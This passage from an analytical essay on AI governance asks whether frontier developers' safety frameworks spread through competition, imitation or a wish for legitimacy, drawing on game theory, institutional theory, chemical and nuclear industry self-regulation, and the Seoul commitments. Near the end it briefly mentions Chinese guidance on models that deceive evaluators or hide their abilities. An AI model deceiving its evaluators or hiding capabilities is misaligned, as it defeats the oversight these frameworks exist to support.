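| Templates for law | Statutes require what leaders already do, and laggards comply | Legislators draw on other sources or pass nothing |

Similar policies alone would not show that any of these channels was at work. Dubach suggests in *Two Anthropics* that the resemblance between Anthropic's framework and those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind may reflect parallel development. Karnofsky says in his Carnegie Endowment primer that he had been privately encouraging companies to adopt if-then commitments, so some of the resemblance may also come from his advice.

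### Karnofsky's case for releasing rough commitments

Rivals can copy a practice only after somebody publishes it, and the first version will probably be poor. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues that companies should publish anyway. He borrows the software industry's idea of a minimum viable product, a basic version that a company releases early and improves as it learns what is wrong with it.

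His argument starts from what rigorous risk management would require. American nuclear regulators can quantify risk partly because they study a narrow set of accidents, those that damage the reactor core and release radioactivity. Drug regulators measure predefined health effects. To assess whether AI could help someone build a biological weapon, a company would need to know which weapons and which people to consider, how much a model would help them, and which safeguards would stop it. The worry is about models that don't exist yet, so there are no past incidents to study. Companies may be unable to get solid answers until dangerous models exist, and by then the risk could already be serious.

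Karnofsky thinks mature standards could take decades, as they did in other industries. Given how long the wait could be, he finds it unappealing and unrealistic either to halt AI development until the standards are ready or to let it continue without restrictions until then. He argues that the practical alternative to a rough commitment is usually no risk management at all until the dangers are clearer.

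The early frameworks were explicitly provisional. OpenAI labelled its framework "Beta" and called its estimates of the danger levels speculative, and Google DeepMind called its framework exploratory. Karnofsky asks critics to focus less on missing rigour and more on how often companies revise their frameworks, and on whether they list open questions and then resolve them. He was not satisfied by that measure in December 2024, because companies had published few revisions and many had no framework.

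Governments can't easily revise laws, since every amendment reopens the political fight. Karnofsky therefore suggests laws that require general features, such as outside audits, and leave the details to companies. He also suggests institutes that can publish findings but not enforce them, and broad rules on who can sue over AI harms.

His case against waiting is persuasive, but the comparison with software has a weakness. Users complain about a bad product or stop using it, whereas an inadequate safeguard may go unnoticed for years, and the first clear sign of the problem could be a disaster. Testing can supply some of the missing feedback, but only if a company has said what result would count as failure. *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a commitment without a defined risk threshold can't be falsified and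 lets a company change its standard later. Counting revisions does not solve this, because a revision that weakens a promise counts as much as one that strengthens it. The second half of Karnofsky's test, whether companies resolve the questions they have listed, is harder to satisfy by weakening promises.

Karnofsky discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. These ties are a reason to want evidence from people with less at stake, though they are not an objection to his reasoning.

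### When companies will cooperate

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, asked when a company would be careful if it expected others to be careful too. They begin with a collective action problem, in which every company would prefer an industry where all are careful, but each expects to gain by cutting corners. In their two-company version, let *p* be the probability, in one company's estimation, that its rival will be careful. The company's payoff is *a* if both are careful, *b* if it is careful alone, *c* if it cuts corners alone, and *d* if both cut corners. Being careful is worthwhile when

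*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Five conditions make this more likely:

- High trust: the company thinks its rival will probably be careful (high *p*).
- Shared upside: both gain a lot if both are careful (high *a*).
- Low exposure: being careful alone is not very costly (high *b*).
- Low advantage: cutting corners alone brings little reward (low *c*).
- Shared downside: both do badly if both cut corners (low *d*).

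Take the illustrative values *a* = 10, *b* = 0, *c* = 8 and *d* = 4. The company should be careful if it thinks the chance that its rival will be careful is above two-thirds. If *b* rises to 2, because a careful company keeps more of its customers than expected, a chance above one-half is enough. If *c* rises to 12 instead, cutting corners has the higher payoff whatever the rival does, so the company should cut corners even if it is certain that its rival will be careful.

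The channels can change these numbers. Proof of feasibility raises *b*, penalties from customers or the law reduce *c*, and openness about a company's conduct can raise *p*. But a leader known to be careful has already pushed its rival's *p* close to 1, so the rival only has to compare *a* with *c*. The leader's example may be enough if *a* is higher, but if *c* is higher, the rival does best by letting the leader be careful alone. In the short races that Han and colleagues model, developers face this temptation unless the risk of disaster is high, so a leader's good example may only give a rival the chance to overtake it.

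Like Armstrong and colleagues, Askell and colleagues expect the most trouble when the leading companies are close together, but they also give reasons for optimism. Companies deal with one another repeatedly, so they can build trust and retaliate against a rival that cuts corners. Being first may matter less than people assume, since later entrants can learn from a pioneer's research and mistakes. Askell and colleagues think regulation, liability and market pressure are the most likely reasons drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety, even though they too gain from reaching the market early.

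OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) recommended communicating risks and benefits, collaborating on technical work, increasing transparency and creating incentives to meet standards. OpenAI had gone further in 2018, promising that if another safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. If companies had believed such promises from one another, much of the reward for cutting corners would have disappeared.

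### The cost of staying at the frontier

Rivals have little reason to copy a company that is far behind. Dubach objects that Anthropic's strategy requires it to stay competitive in building what it calls dangerous. Each strong model it releases gives rivals another reason to hurry. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, an extra team usually makes the others take more risks, so a careful entrant may do harm before it influences anyone. Its influence on rivals has to be strong enough to make up for that harm.

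Dubach adds that rivals will have less incentive to copy Anthropic as it becomes a serious competitor for revenue and contracts. This argument is less convincing, because if companies copy success, as Alchian expected, Anthropic's commercial success should make its practices more attractive.

Defenders of the strategy reply that others would build frontier models anyway, so a careful company that stayed out would lose its influence and barely slow the field. If its models fell behind, rivals would take its failure as proof that caution is bad for business. A company near the front is also more credible when it asks everyone to slow down, because nobody can dismiss the request as an attempt to catch up. But the claim that others would build the models anyway is stronger for a newcomer than for a company that sets the pace, since the field might move more slowly without the leader.

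Amodei's own example of restraint is the first version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He says Anthropic held it back for about six months, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, because it was unsure the model was safe and did not want to start a race. He says the delay had real commercial consequences. OpenAI released ChatGPT and the race began anyway, which supports the claim that one company's absence would change little. It also means that Anthropic's main rival did not follow its example when Anthropic gave up the most to be careful.

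## The case that practices spread for legitimacy, not results

OpenAI published a safety framework within months of Anthropic's, but it did not imitate Anthropic's delay of Claude. Sociologists who study institutions would not be surprised, because they think organizations adopt practices mainly for legitimacy, which they have when governments, staff, customers and the public accept them as proper organizations of their kind. A framework takes little work to write and anyone can read it, while a delay is expensive and few people outside the company ever learn of it.

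This view conflicts with the other two, which assume that a practice's effects determine whether it spreads. If companies mainly want legitimacy, every developer could publish a framework without making any model safer or losing any time to its rivals.

### Three reasons organizations grow alike

In *The iron cage revisited* (1983, reprinted in 2000), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that organizations in the same field become more alike as their managers try to improve them. They attributed this to compulsion, imitation under uncertainty, and shared professional norms.

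*Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity* (Harrison, 2024) describes how WNET, a public television station in New York, came to look like any other broadcaster. The station depended on government money, which the Reagan administration had cut, so it had to avoid upsetting its critics in Washington. Consultants advised it to replace its many small, independent departments with a more top-down structure. These pressures could change the station whether or not the new structure produced better television.

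Compulsion includes political pressure as well as law. At the 2024 Seoul summit, governments got AI companies to promise to publish safety frameworks. No company faced a fine for staying out, but a refusal would have been conspicuous. This pressure can be weak once the summit is over. Mistral, for example, had promised a framework but still had none in December 2025.

Imitation under uncertainty is the pressure closest to Alchian's account of copying, but DiMaggio and Powell's version doesn't require the copied practice to have succeeded at anything. In its first framework, OpenAI called its estimates of the danger levels speculative, but it still sorted dangers into ascending levels, as Anthropic had done. A manager who has to set the threshold somewhere can defend a familiar format more easily than an original one.

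Professional norms spread through people who have similar training or who advise several organizations. DiMaggio and Powell compared consulting firms to Johnny Appleseed, the American folk hero who planted apple trees wherever he went. Karnofsky played a similar role among AI developers when he privately encouraged them to adopt if-then commitments, as did METR, which introduced the idea of frameworks for such commitments.

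A practice that spreads for the sake of appearances can still work. The theory also needs evidence that the practices actually spread. Boxenbaum, in *Isomorphism, diffusion and decoupling*, points out that many researchers reversed the original argument by treating similarity as a cause of diffusion rather than a possible outcome. Similar frameworks are therefore compatible with the institutional view but don't establish it.

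### How a practice can spread without changing much

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, distinguish an organization's daily work from its formal structure, which is the blueprint of its departments, positions and programmes and the policies that are supposed to connect them. They argue that much of this structure comes from "myths", widely accepted rules about the proper way to pursue a purpose. Organizations follow these rules without checking whether they help, though the rules need not be false. A company with a recognized safety programme looks modern and responsible, and can defend itself better if someone later accuses it of negligence.

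General rules often fit particular work badly. In one of Meyer and Rowan's examples, a bus company must serve its required routes even when there are few passengers. An organization would waste money if it enforced every such rule and lose support if it ignored them. It could also admit that its structure doesn't suit its work, or promise to reform. OpenAI made such a promise when it called its framework "Beta". Meyer and Rowan thought that promising reform undermines an organization's current structure, because it implies that the proper structure is still to come.

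Meyer and Rowan's answer is decoupling, in which an organization adopts a practice on paper while daily work goes on as before. Managers leave the work to professionals and don't look closely. They state goals vaguely, collect little information about results, and turn inspection into a ceremony. Hospitals, for example, promise to treat patients rather than cure them, and try to ignore their cure rates.

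Decoupling does not require anyone to lie. Meyer and Rowan write that the confidence people express in these structures is "in no way fraudulent", and that committed staff often work informally to make things turn out well. A safety team's sincerity is therefore poor evidence that a framework governs the company's decisions. Outsiders may go along with decoupling too, since people who rely on an organization often prefer not to inspect it.

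The harder it is for outsiders to judge what an organization produces, the more it can adopt practices for legitimacy rather than results. Customers and governments can inspect a manufacturer's cars, but they can't judge a school's graduates as easily. Frontier developers are in both positions, because public leaderboards rank their models' abilities while even specialists struggle to measure the models' safety. A developer might therefore manage its capability work closely but do much of its safety work for appearance.

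Applied to AI companies, the theory yields some fairly specific predictions:

- Companies publish documents quickly, but change their decisions about training and release slowly.
- The wording is detailed where compliance is cheap and vague where it could stop a product.
- Documents at different companies grow alike while conduct continues to differ.
- Companies welcome outside assessment that they control and avoid assessment that they don't.

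It would be evidence against the theory if a company gave up substantial revenue because its framework required it to, without pressure from a law or scandal, or if it let an outsider publish damaging findings without needing its approval. A gap between a company's written policy and its conduct is weaker evidence for the theory than it may seem, because a company can write a policy in weeks but may need years to build the routines to carry it out. The gap should shrink over time if the company is still implementing the policy, and persist if the policy is ceremonial.

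Some evidence of decoupling comes from technology companies. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 people in the United States who were working on AI ethics at such companies or had done so within the previous three years. Many had established release procedures, documentation and reusable tools, but they had much less effect on products. Ethics staff had no authority over products, depended on the support of senior managers, and clashed with product teams over features and deadlines. They also struggled to make a case about speculative harms. They did best when they presented a change as a response to regulation or as ordinary quality control, and other concerns made little progress.

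Interviews record how the work looked to people who had often lost the argument, and most AI ethics work concerns problems such as unfair treatment of users, not the severe risks in safety frameworks. Work on severe risks may be harder to argue for because those risks are more speculative. But it may also be easier, because nine of the twelve frameworks that METR compared state conditions for halting a release, which gives the staff responsible a written rule to cite.

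### Whether selection can explain much among so few companies

Supporters of the institutional view can also argue that selection plays little role in this industry. The economist Edith Penrose made the general objection in 1952 in *Biological Analogies in the Theory of the Firm*, which criticized Alchian among others. She argued that firms choose deliberately, so an explanation borrowed from biology leaves out the human purposes that matter most.

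Her objection is stronger for AI than for most industries. There are fewer than a dozen frontier developers, and few leading ones have gone out of business. Several belong to rich parent companies. Alphabet can fund Google DeepMind from its advertising revenue, and Meta and Alibaba can support their AI work in the same way, so a poor model doesn't threaten the company's survival. A few executives also make the important decisions, so asking Amodei what he was worried about would do more to explain why Anthropic held back the first Claude than studying survival rates would.

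The small number of companies also makes selection hard to detect. With only nine, the correlation between growth and safety would have to be stronger than about 0.67, positive or negative, to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A weaker but real tendency for careful companies to grow faster or more slowly would probably go unnoticed.

Evolutionary economists can reasonably reply that selection does not require firms to fail. In Nelson and Winter's theory, profitable firms expand and others copy their routines, and both processes can change an industry a great deal while every firm survives. The three invented companies in the Price equation example all survived, yet firm-level selection still raised the average safety score by 1.7 points. A rich parent company can keep a losing AI division open, but it can't make customers use the division's models. Selection can also operate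 when managers make deliberate choices. Alchian accepted that managers have plans, but denied that those plans determine who prospers under uncertainty.

The reply shows that selection could be at work, but not that its effect is large. It also depends partly on copying, which the institutional view explains in its own way. Meyer and Rowan also argue for a kind of selection, in which organizations that adopt accepted structures gain resources and survive longer, whatever the structures achieve. Their extreme case is defence contractors whom governments pay for following agreed procedures even if the product is ineffective. The two views therefore disagree less about whether selection operates than about whether it favours results or legitimacy. In a population this small and young, most of the change in safety practices is likely to come from decisions inside companies, and the reasons for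 those decisions matter more than differences in growth.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Other industries have run programmes long enough for researchers to check whether adoption changed anything. The closest comparison is Responsible Care, which the American chemical industry's main trade association created in 1989, a few years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. Nash compared several environmental codes and concluded that trade associations impose them on members only where citizens and government think an industry lacks self-control, can't be trusted or is inherently unsafe.

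The association required every member to adopt ten principles and six codes, containing more than 100 management practices. The codes specified activities rather than results. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but it chose its own target and could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each year it assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association could expel members but had never done so for failing to meet the requirements. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Safety frameworks have a similar design, since each developer sets its own thresholds and largely reports on itself.

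*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) sets out two opposing predictions. Members might improve faster than other companies, because they would shame laggards, absorb new values and share good methods. Or they might improve more slowly, because membership made all of them look responsible, protecting the worst from criticism. Membership could also help a company sued after an accident, because the company could say that it had followed accepted practice.

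To test these predictions, King and Lenox used the emissions data that factories must report to the US Environmental Protection Agency. They followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987, before the programme began, to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then compared each facility's emissions with the amount predicted from its size and type of production, and measured how much each firm improved from year to year.

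The firms that joined tended to be large, well known and focused on chemicals, so they had the most to lose from the industry's bad name. They also polluted more than similar firms that stayed out. King and Lenox found no evidence that membership made firms improve faster. Members improved more slowly than non-members in one of their two kinds of analysis. In the other, which compares each firm with itself over time, the difference was not statistically significant.

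In a later working paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger questioned both results. Firms that join may already differ from those that don't, which would distort the first analysis. Few plants changed their membership status, which makes the second imprecise. They also distrusted the data on changes in output, because a plant whose output had fallen by a fifth might report the ratio of new to old output as 0.8, 8 or 80.

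Gamper-Rabindran and Finger relied on the fact that firms join the programme as a whole. If a company faces local pressure over a plant in New Jersey, it becomes more likely to join, and its plant in Louisiana then becomes a member for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. They used this accidental membership to estimate the programme's effect on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. On average, members' plants did not reduce their pollution relative to comparable plants. In several versions of the analysis, their toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee rose by 7–9% relative to the others, which would cancel about a year of the industry's normal progress.

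Comparisons of this kind would miss a benefit that reached members and non-members alike. Responsible Care asked members to audit and train their suppliers and customers, and it may have raised expectations of companies that never joined. Lenox attributed the whole industry's improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In response to his research, the industry pointed out that it had replaced the codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification.

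The evidence on accidents is more favourable to the programme and complicates the institutional view. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) used a similar method on 2,963 plants and concluded that membership improved safety. The results plausibly differ because an explosion destroys the owner's plant, while emissions mostly harm the neighbours. Companies therefore had their own reasons to follow the advice on accidents, even though nobody enforced it. If AI developers behave in the same way, their frameworks should do most to prevent the theft of model weights, which are valuable property, and least to prevent harms that fall entirely on outsiders.

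Membership also seems to have brought a benefit that did not depend on cleaner plants. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that after a major industry crisis, an accident at one chemical firm harmed other firms more than before, and that this harm fell once the industry had a self-regulatory body. The industry's standing recovered while its members polluted as much as comparable firms, which is close to what the theory of decoupling predicts. But if members were having fewer accidents, outsiders may have had good reason to blame the rest of the industry less for each one.

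### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Like Responsible Care, it came from an industry that had lost public trust and feared what one member's failure could do to the rest. But INPO sends teams that include staff from other operators to inspect each plant, and the industry's insurers take its assessments into account. INPO can also turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can close a plant. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice shown the commission its assessment of a member. The commission then did its own inspection, and in one case it ordered a shutdown.

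A credible threat does not need frequent use, so two cases in the life of an institute can be enough. An operator that ignored a bad INPO assessment risked higher costs, the contempt of its peers and, at worst, closure. Under Responsible Care, a company risked only the contempt of its peers. King and Lenox attribute this partly to antitrust law, which restricts the penalties that competitors can agree to impose on one another. INPO could leave the heaviest penalty, closure, to a regulator.

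The statistical evidence behind INPO's reputation is weaker than the evidence against Responsible Care. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in concentrated industries, nearly all firms usually adopt a programme at about the same time, which leaves no similar non-members for comparison. The government also closely supervised the nuclear industry, so INPO can't be credited with all the improvements. If every leading AI developer publishes a framework, researchers will likewise be unable to measure the effect by comparing developers with and without one.

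### Sanctions, inspection and shared exposure

Two industries can't show which of their many differences mattered most, but the main ones are clear enough to compare with AI.

| | Responsible Care before 2002 | INPO | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Expulsion in theory, never for poor performance | Insurers' terms; a regulator that can close plants | Very few from the industry; new laws add some |
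| Inspection | Companies assess themselves | Teams from outside the plant | Partial, often by assessors the company invites |
| Shared exposure to one company's accident | High | High | Real but uneven |
| Competition among members | Strong | Weak when INPO began | Very strong |

Shared exposure was high in both older industries, so it can't explain why their programmes differed. It gives companies a reason to set up a common programme, and then a reason to let others pay for it. Gunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, identified collective action problems of this kind in Responsible Care. AI developers have some shared exposure, since a disaster caused by one company's model could bring strict regulation on all of them. But the public knows several of these companies by name, and if one caused a smaller accident, its customers might move to a rival.

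Inspection alone may not be enough. In 2005, Responsible Care made outside certification mandatory. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, compared members with non-members before and after the change, using data on 1,136 facilities from 1996 to 2010, and found no statistically significant effect on accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that auditing will turn a ceremonial practice into a real one. INPO's inspectors had the backing of insurers and a regulator, while most people who now assess AI models have no backing from either.

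Their small number gives AI developers one advantage over the chemical industry. King and Lenox draw on the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that large groups need sanctions to stop members from leaving the work to others. In a small group, one or two members may care enough about the result to do more than their share. A chemical industry of about 1,500 firms could not rely on this, but an AI industry of nine companies might. The hope that safety-minded leaders can raise their rivals' standards depends on a similar effort by a few companies.

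The last row of the table is less encouraging. Two years before INPO began, Meyer and Rowan used American utilities as an example of firms whose survival was practically guaranteed, because state-regulated rates secured their profits whatever their costs. A nuclear operator could usually recover extra safety spending from its customers, and it lost little by teaching another operator how to run a reactor well. INPO's members therefore gave up little for safety, unlike companies racing to release the next model.

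## Whether companies copied one another: safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

The chemical industry's trade association gave all its members the same codes at the same time, so there was no question of one firm copying another. AI developers instead published their safety frameworks one by one over about eighteen months. The order of publication and the wording give some evidence of whether companies copied one another or responded separately to the same advisers and governments.

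### Who published, and when

METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first on 19 September of that year. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul hosted by Britain and South Korea, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. According to MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, NVIDIA, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined them on 7 February, which brought the total to twenty.

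| Company | Framework published | Months since the first | Signed the Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19 September 2023 | 0 | May 2024 |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 3 | May 2024 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 8 | May 2024 |
| Magic | By August 2024 | At most 11 | February 2025 |
| Naver | 2024, after Seoul | 8–15 | May 2024 |
| Meta | 3 February 2025 | 17 | May 2024 |
| G42 | February 2025 | 17 | May 2024 |
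| Cohere | February 2025 | 17 | May 2024 |
| Microsoft | 8 February 2025 | 17 | May 2024 |
| Amazon | February 2025 | 17 | May 2024 |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | 17 | May 2024 |
| NVIDIA | February or March 2025 | 17–18 | February 2025 |

Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)* reproduces a METR list that gives the exact dates for Meta and Microsoft. Some of the other dates are ranges inferred from METR's successive reports. For example, Magic's policy appears in METR's August 2024 comparison, and NVIDIA was not yet on a METR list that already included xAI's draft.

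Three companies published safety frameworks in the first eight months, two in roughly the next eight, and then seven within about two months around the Paris deadline. METR counted twelve frameworks by March 2025 and still twelve in December. The Future of Life Institute's evidence on nine leading companies, which runs to 3 June 2026, shows no new publishers among them either. Amodei's claim that the others followed within months therefore fits OpenAI and, more loosely, Google DeepMind. The rest published after the Seoul commitments, most of them more than a year after Anthropic.

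Copying alone would probably have produced a different pattern of adoption. If each signatory without a framework were equally likely to copy any signatory that had one, the pace of adoption would be proportional to *a*(20 − *a*), where *a* is the number of adopters among the twenty. That product is 51 with three adopters, 75 with five and 96 with twelve, so adoption should have been close to its fastest after March 2025. Two companies published in the eight months before the cluster, so at the faster pace about three more should have published by December, but none did. The numbers are too small to rule out chance, and the remaining companies may have been the least interested from the start. Still, the burst of publication at the deadline and the lack of any afterward suggest that many companies published because they had promised to.

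All twelve publishers are among the twenty signatories. In December 2025, METR listed six of the other eight as having published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu (now Z.ai). IBM had summarized its existing governance practices without setting out how it would manage severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework only for AI that runs on its devices. Ten months after the deadline, six of the original sixteen signatories, including IBM and Samsung, had not done what they promised.

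Mistral and Z.ai still had no framework in June 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) listed Z.ai's framework as published. That entry was probably a mistake, because METR's list from a month later and the Institute's 2026 edition contradict it.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

The text is short enough to check a framework against. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy, has eight numbered paragraphs. Under them, a company undertakes to:

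- assess the risks of its frontier models before release and, as appropriate, before and during training;
- set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, explain how it chose them, and give specific examples;
- explain which safeguards will keep the risks within those thresholds, including security for unreleased model weights;
- set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, and in the extreme not develop or release the model at all if safeguards can't reduce the risk enough;
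- keep improving its methods, and assign staff, responsibilities and resources to the work;
- report publicly on how it carries all this out, and explain what part governments, academics and other outsiders play in checking it.

The fourth undertaking is an if-then commitment. Only three companies had published anything like it before Seoul, where sixteen promised to write one. How much it constrains a company depends on the thresholds, which each company sets for itself with advice from "trusted actors". Observers should be able to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, according to a note at the end of the text, but nobody has the job of checking.

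The commitments also let companies change their approach later if they explain why publicly, and withhold details that are commercially sensitive or would increase risk. They cover only "frontier AI", defined as general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones, so a signatory whose models lag behind the leaders' could plausibly argue that it has nothing to report. That might excuse some of the companies that never published a framework, though they knew roughly how good their models were when they signed.

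Nine days after the Paris summit opened, The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies' promises, found that most of the original signatories had failed on at least one component. It named Meta and xAI as well as Mistral, which had published nothing. The dates above therefore show only whether a company published a document, not whether it kept its promise.

### What the frameworks share

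In August 2024, METR listed the elements common to Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks. In March 2025 it checked the nine later frameworks for the same elements, and it repeated the comparison in December. The table shows the December results for those nine beside the text of the Seoul commitments.

| Element | In the Seoul text? | Later frameworks with it (of nine) |
|---|---|---|
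| Capability thresholds | Yes | 6 |
| Security for model weights | Yes | 8 |
| Safeguards on released models | Yes | 9 |
| Conditions for halting release | Yes | 6 |
| Conditions for halting development | Yes | 5 |
| Testing that draws out full capabilities | No | 4 |
| Timing of tests | Yes | 6 |
| Accountability | Yes | 9 |
| Process for revising the framework | In part | 9 |

The frameworks from Meta, G42 and Microsoft have all nine elements. Cohere's has four, with no thresholds and no condition for halting. Its title resembles that of Anthropic's framework, but its subject is less similar, since it mainly covers risks to Cohere's business customers, such as insecure code and illegal discrimination.

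Eight of the nine elements are at least partly in the Seoul text, so the overlap is weaker evidence of copying than it first appears. A company could have arrived at most of them by working through its own promises, without reading a rival's framework. The remaining element, testing that draws out a model's full capabilities, is more useful for detecting copying because all three early frameworks contain it and the Seoul text does not. Four later companies (Meta, G42, Microsoft and Amazon) included it, so they probably took it from the early frameworks or from an adviser who knew them. But it is also the rarest of the nine elements, which suggests that common instructions from governments explain more of the resemblance than copying does. This evidence is weak, because the difference between four frameworks and five is small.

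METR's counts also depend on judgement. Across all twelve frameworks, it found 84 of a possible 108 elements in March 2025 and 89 in December. Some of the documents had changed in between, but METR credited NVIDIA with two more elements and Cohere with one while listing no update to either framework. METR also took its list of elements from the first three frameworks, so its counts leave out any features that the later ones share only with one another.

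### Borrowed wording

Similar wording is better evidence of copying than similar topics, because companies that answer the same request can still choose their own words. The closest match in METR's excerpts is between OpenAI and Microsoft. OpenAI's 2023 framework graded the danger from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as low, medium, high or critical. A model reached medium if it gave existing experts meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reached high if it enabled an expert to create a novel threat, or someone with basic training to create any threat of this kind. Microsoft's February 2025 framework has the same four grades, with nearly the same combinations of experts, novices, known threats and novel ones. As a major investor in OpenAI, Microsoft had more opportunity than most companies to learn how the scale worked.

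Other resemblances are smaller. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "Critical Capability Levels", and Amazon calls its own "Critical Capability Thresholds". In its first policy, Anthropic compared the danger a model added with what people could already learn from search engines and textbooks. OpenAI made the same comparison three months later, but it is an obvious one that OpenAI may have thought of independently.

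The first companies to follow Anthropic also linked dangerous abilities to stronger precautions, but they did not closely copy its structure. Anthropic gave each model an overall safety level, modeled on the American government's biosafety levels for laboratories. OpenAI scored each danger separately, after taking safeguards into account, and allowed release only for models that scored medium or below. Google DeepMind identified the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then worked out the minimum abilities it would need for each.

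The companies' lists of dangers have not simply converged either. OpenAI's first framework covered persuasion, but the company removed that category in April 2025. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its list. If Google DeepMind was copying OpenAI at all by then, it was copying selectively.

### Common causes

Governments were asking for safety promises before Anthropic published its policy. According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), seven leading companies made pledges in July 2023, and eight more, including Cohere and NVIDIA, joined them on 12 September. Anthropic's policy appeared a week later. The British government then asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its November summit at Bletchley Park. OpenAI published its framework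 the month after that summit, and Google DeepMind published its own days before the Seoul summit. So even the early adopters, whose timing looks most like a response to Anthropic, had other reasons to publish when they did.

Advisers were another shared influence. Besides Karnofsky's private encouragement, companies could draw on METR, which has written example frameworks for developers to adapt and offers to help developers considering one. This role makes METR an awkward judge of how far the idea has spread, and it also chose which elements to count. However, its tables name the companies behind each count and quote their documents.

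Copying could have happened alongside these causes. When officials drafted the Seoul text, they could read Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks, both of which already included the promise to stop if safeguards fall short. A later company that wrote its framework from the Seoul text would have been copying the leaders indirectly. This is a weaker kind of influence than advocates of a race to the top describe, because the later company need not have admired Anthropic or feared comparison with it. But Anthropic's example would still have mattered, since governments would have found it much harder to ask for a type of document that nobody had written.

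I think the deadline explains most of the cluster, and earlier frameworks explain much of what the later companies wrote. Claims that one developer's example persuaded the whole industry go well beyond this evidence. So do claims that the companies only did what governments told them, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published detailed frameworks before the Seoul commitments existed.

### How the idea reached China

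The drafters of the Seoul commitments approached several Chinese companies beforehand, but only Zhipu signed. Singer (2025) reports in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, then signed a domestic set of AI Safety Commitments in December 2024. The China Academy for Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, announced the commitments, and an industry alliance guided by the same ministry led the effort.

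The Chinese commitments cover many of the same practices as the Seoul ones, including attacking a company's own models to find weaknesses, being open about what the models can do, and setting up internal structures to manage security. Some of the language is identical, and Singer concludes that the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese text. This is probably the best-documented case of copying in this history, but a state-backed body did the copying, and companies then signed the result.

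The Seoul text is built around thresholds and what a company will do on reaching them. The Chinese text leaves these out, so a company could keep every promise in it without saying what would make it stop. It has more on protecting data and infrastructure, and a separate line on open-source models. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when the Chinese government wanted to show that it welcomed AI, after its earlier crackdown on technology companies.

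MiniMax and 01.AI signed the Seoul commitments two months later, but no Chinese signatory has published a framework. Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research laboratory, and Concordia AI, an AI safety and governance group, released the nearest Chinese equivalent in 2025. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes their document as a detailed process for monitoring and managing frontier risks. It also reports that DeepSeek was missing from a second round of domestic commitments that year.

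Since then the idea has developed mainly through state-backed testing and standards. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that in July 2025 CAICT published evaluations of fifteen models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu and rated nine of them medium risk. It adds that CAICT anonymizes most of its reported results, so readers can't use them to compare companies, and a company can do little for its reputation by outdoing its rivals. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the director of Shanghai AI Lab chairs a national working group on AI safety standards, and a CAICT official is one of his deputies. The organizations that adapted foreign ideas about frontier risk are thus helping to write the domestic rules.

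CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, from September 2026, describes a system of developer obligations, official standards, security assessments and outside testing. The government's latest guidance covers models that deceive evaluators or hide their abilities, but it imposes no mandatory duties based on a model's capabilities, according to a review by the research firm SemiAnalysis in The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. So concern about severe risks has reached China without the practice of companies publicly committing to thresholds. Chinese developers may be doing more in private, since counts of published tests exclude any they keep to themselves.

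### Evidence that would settle the question

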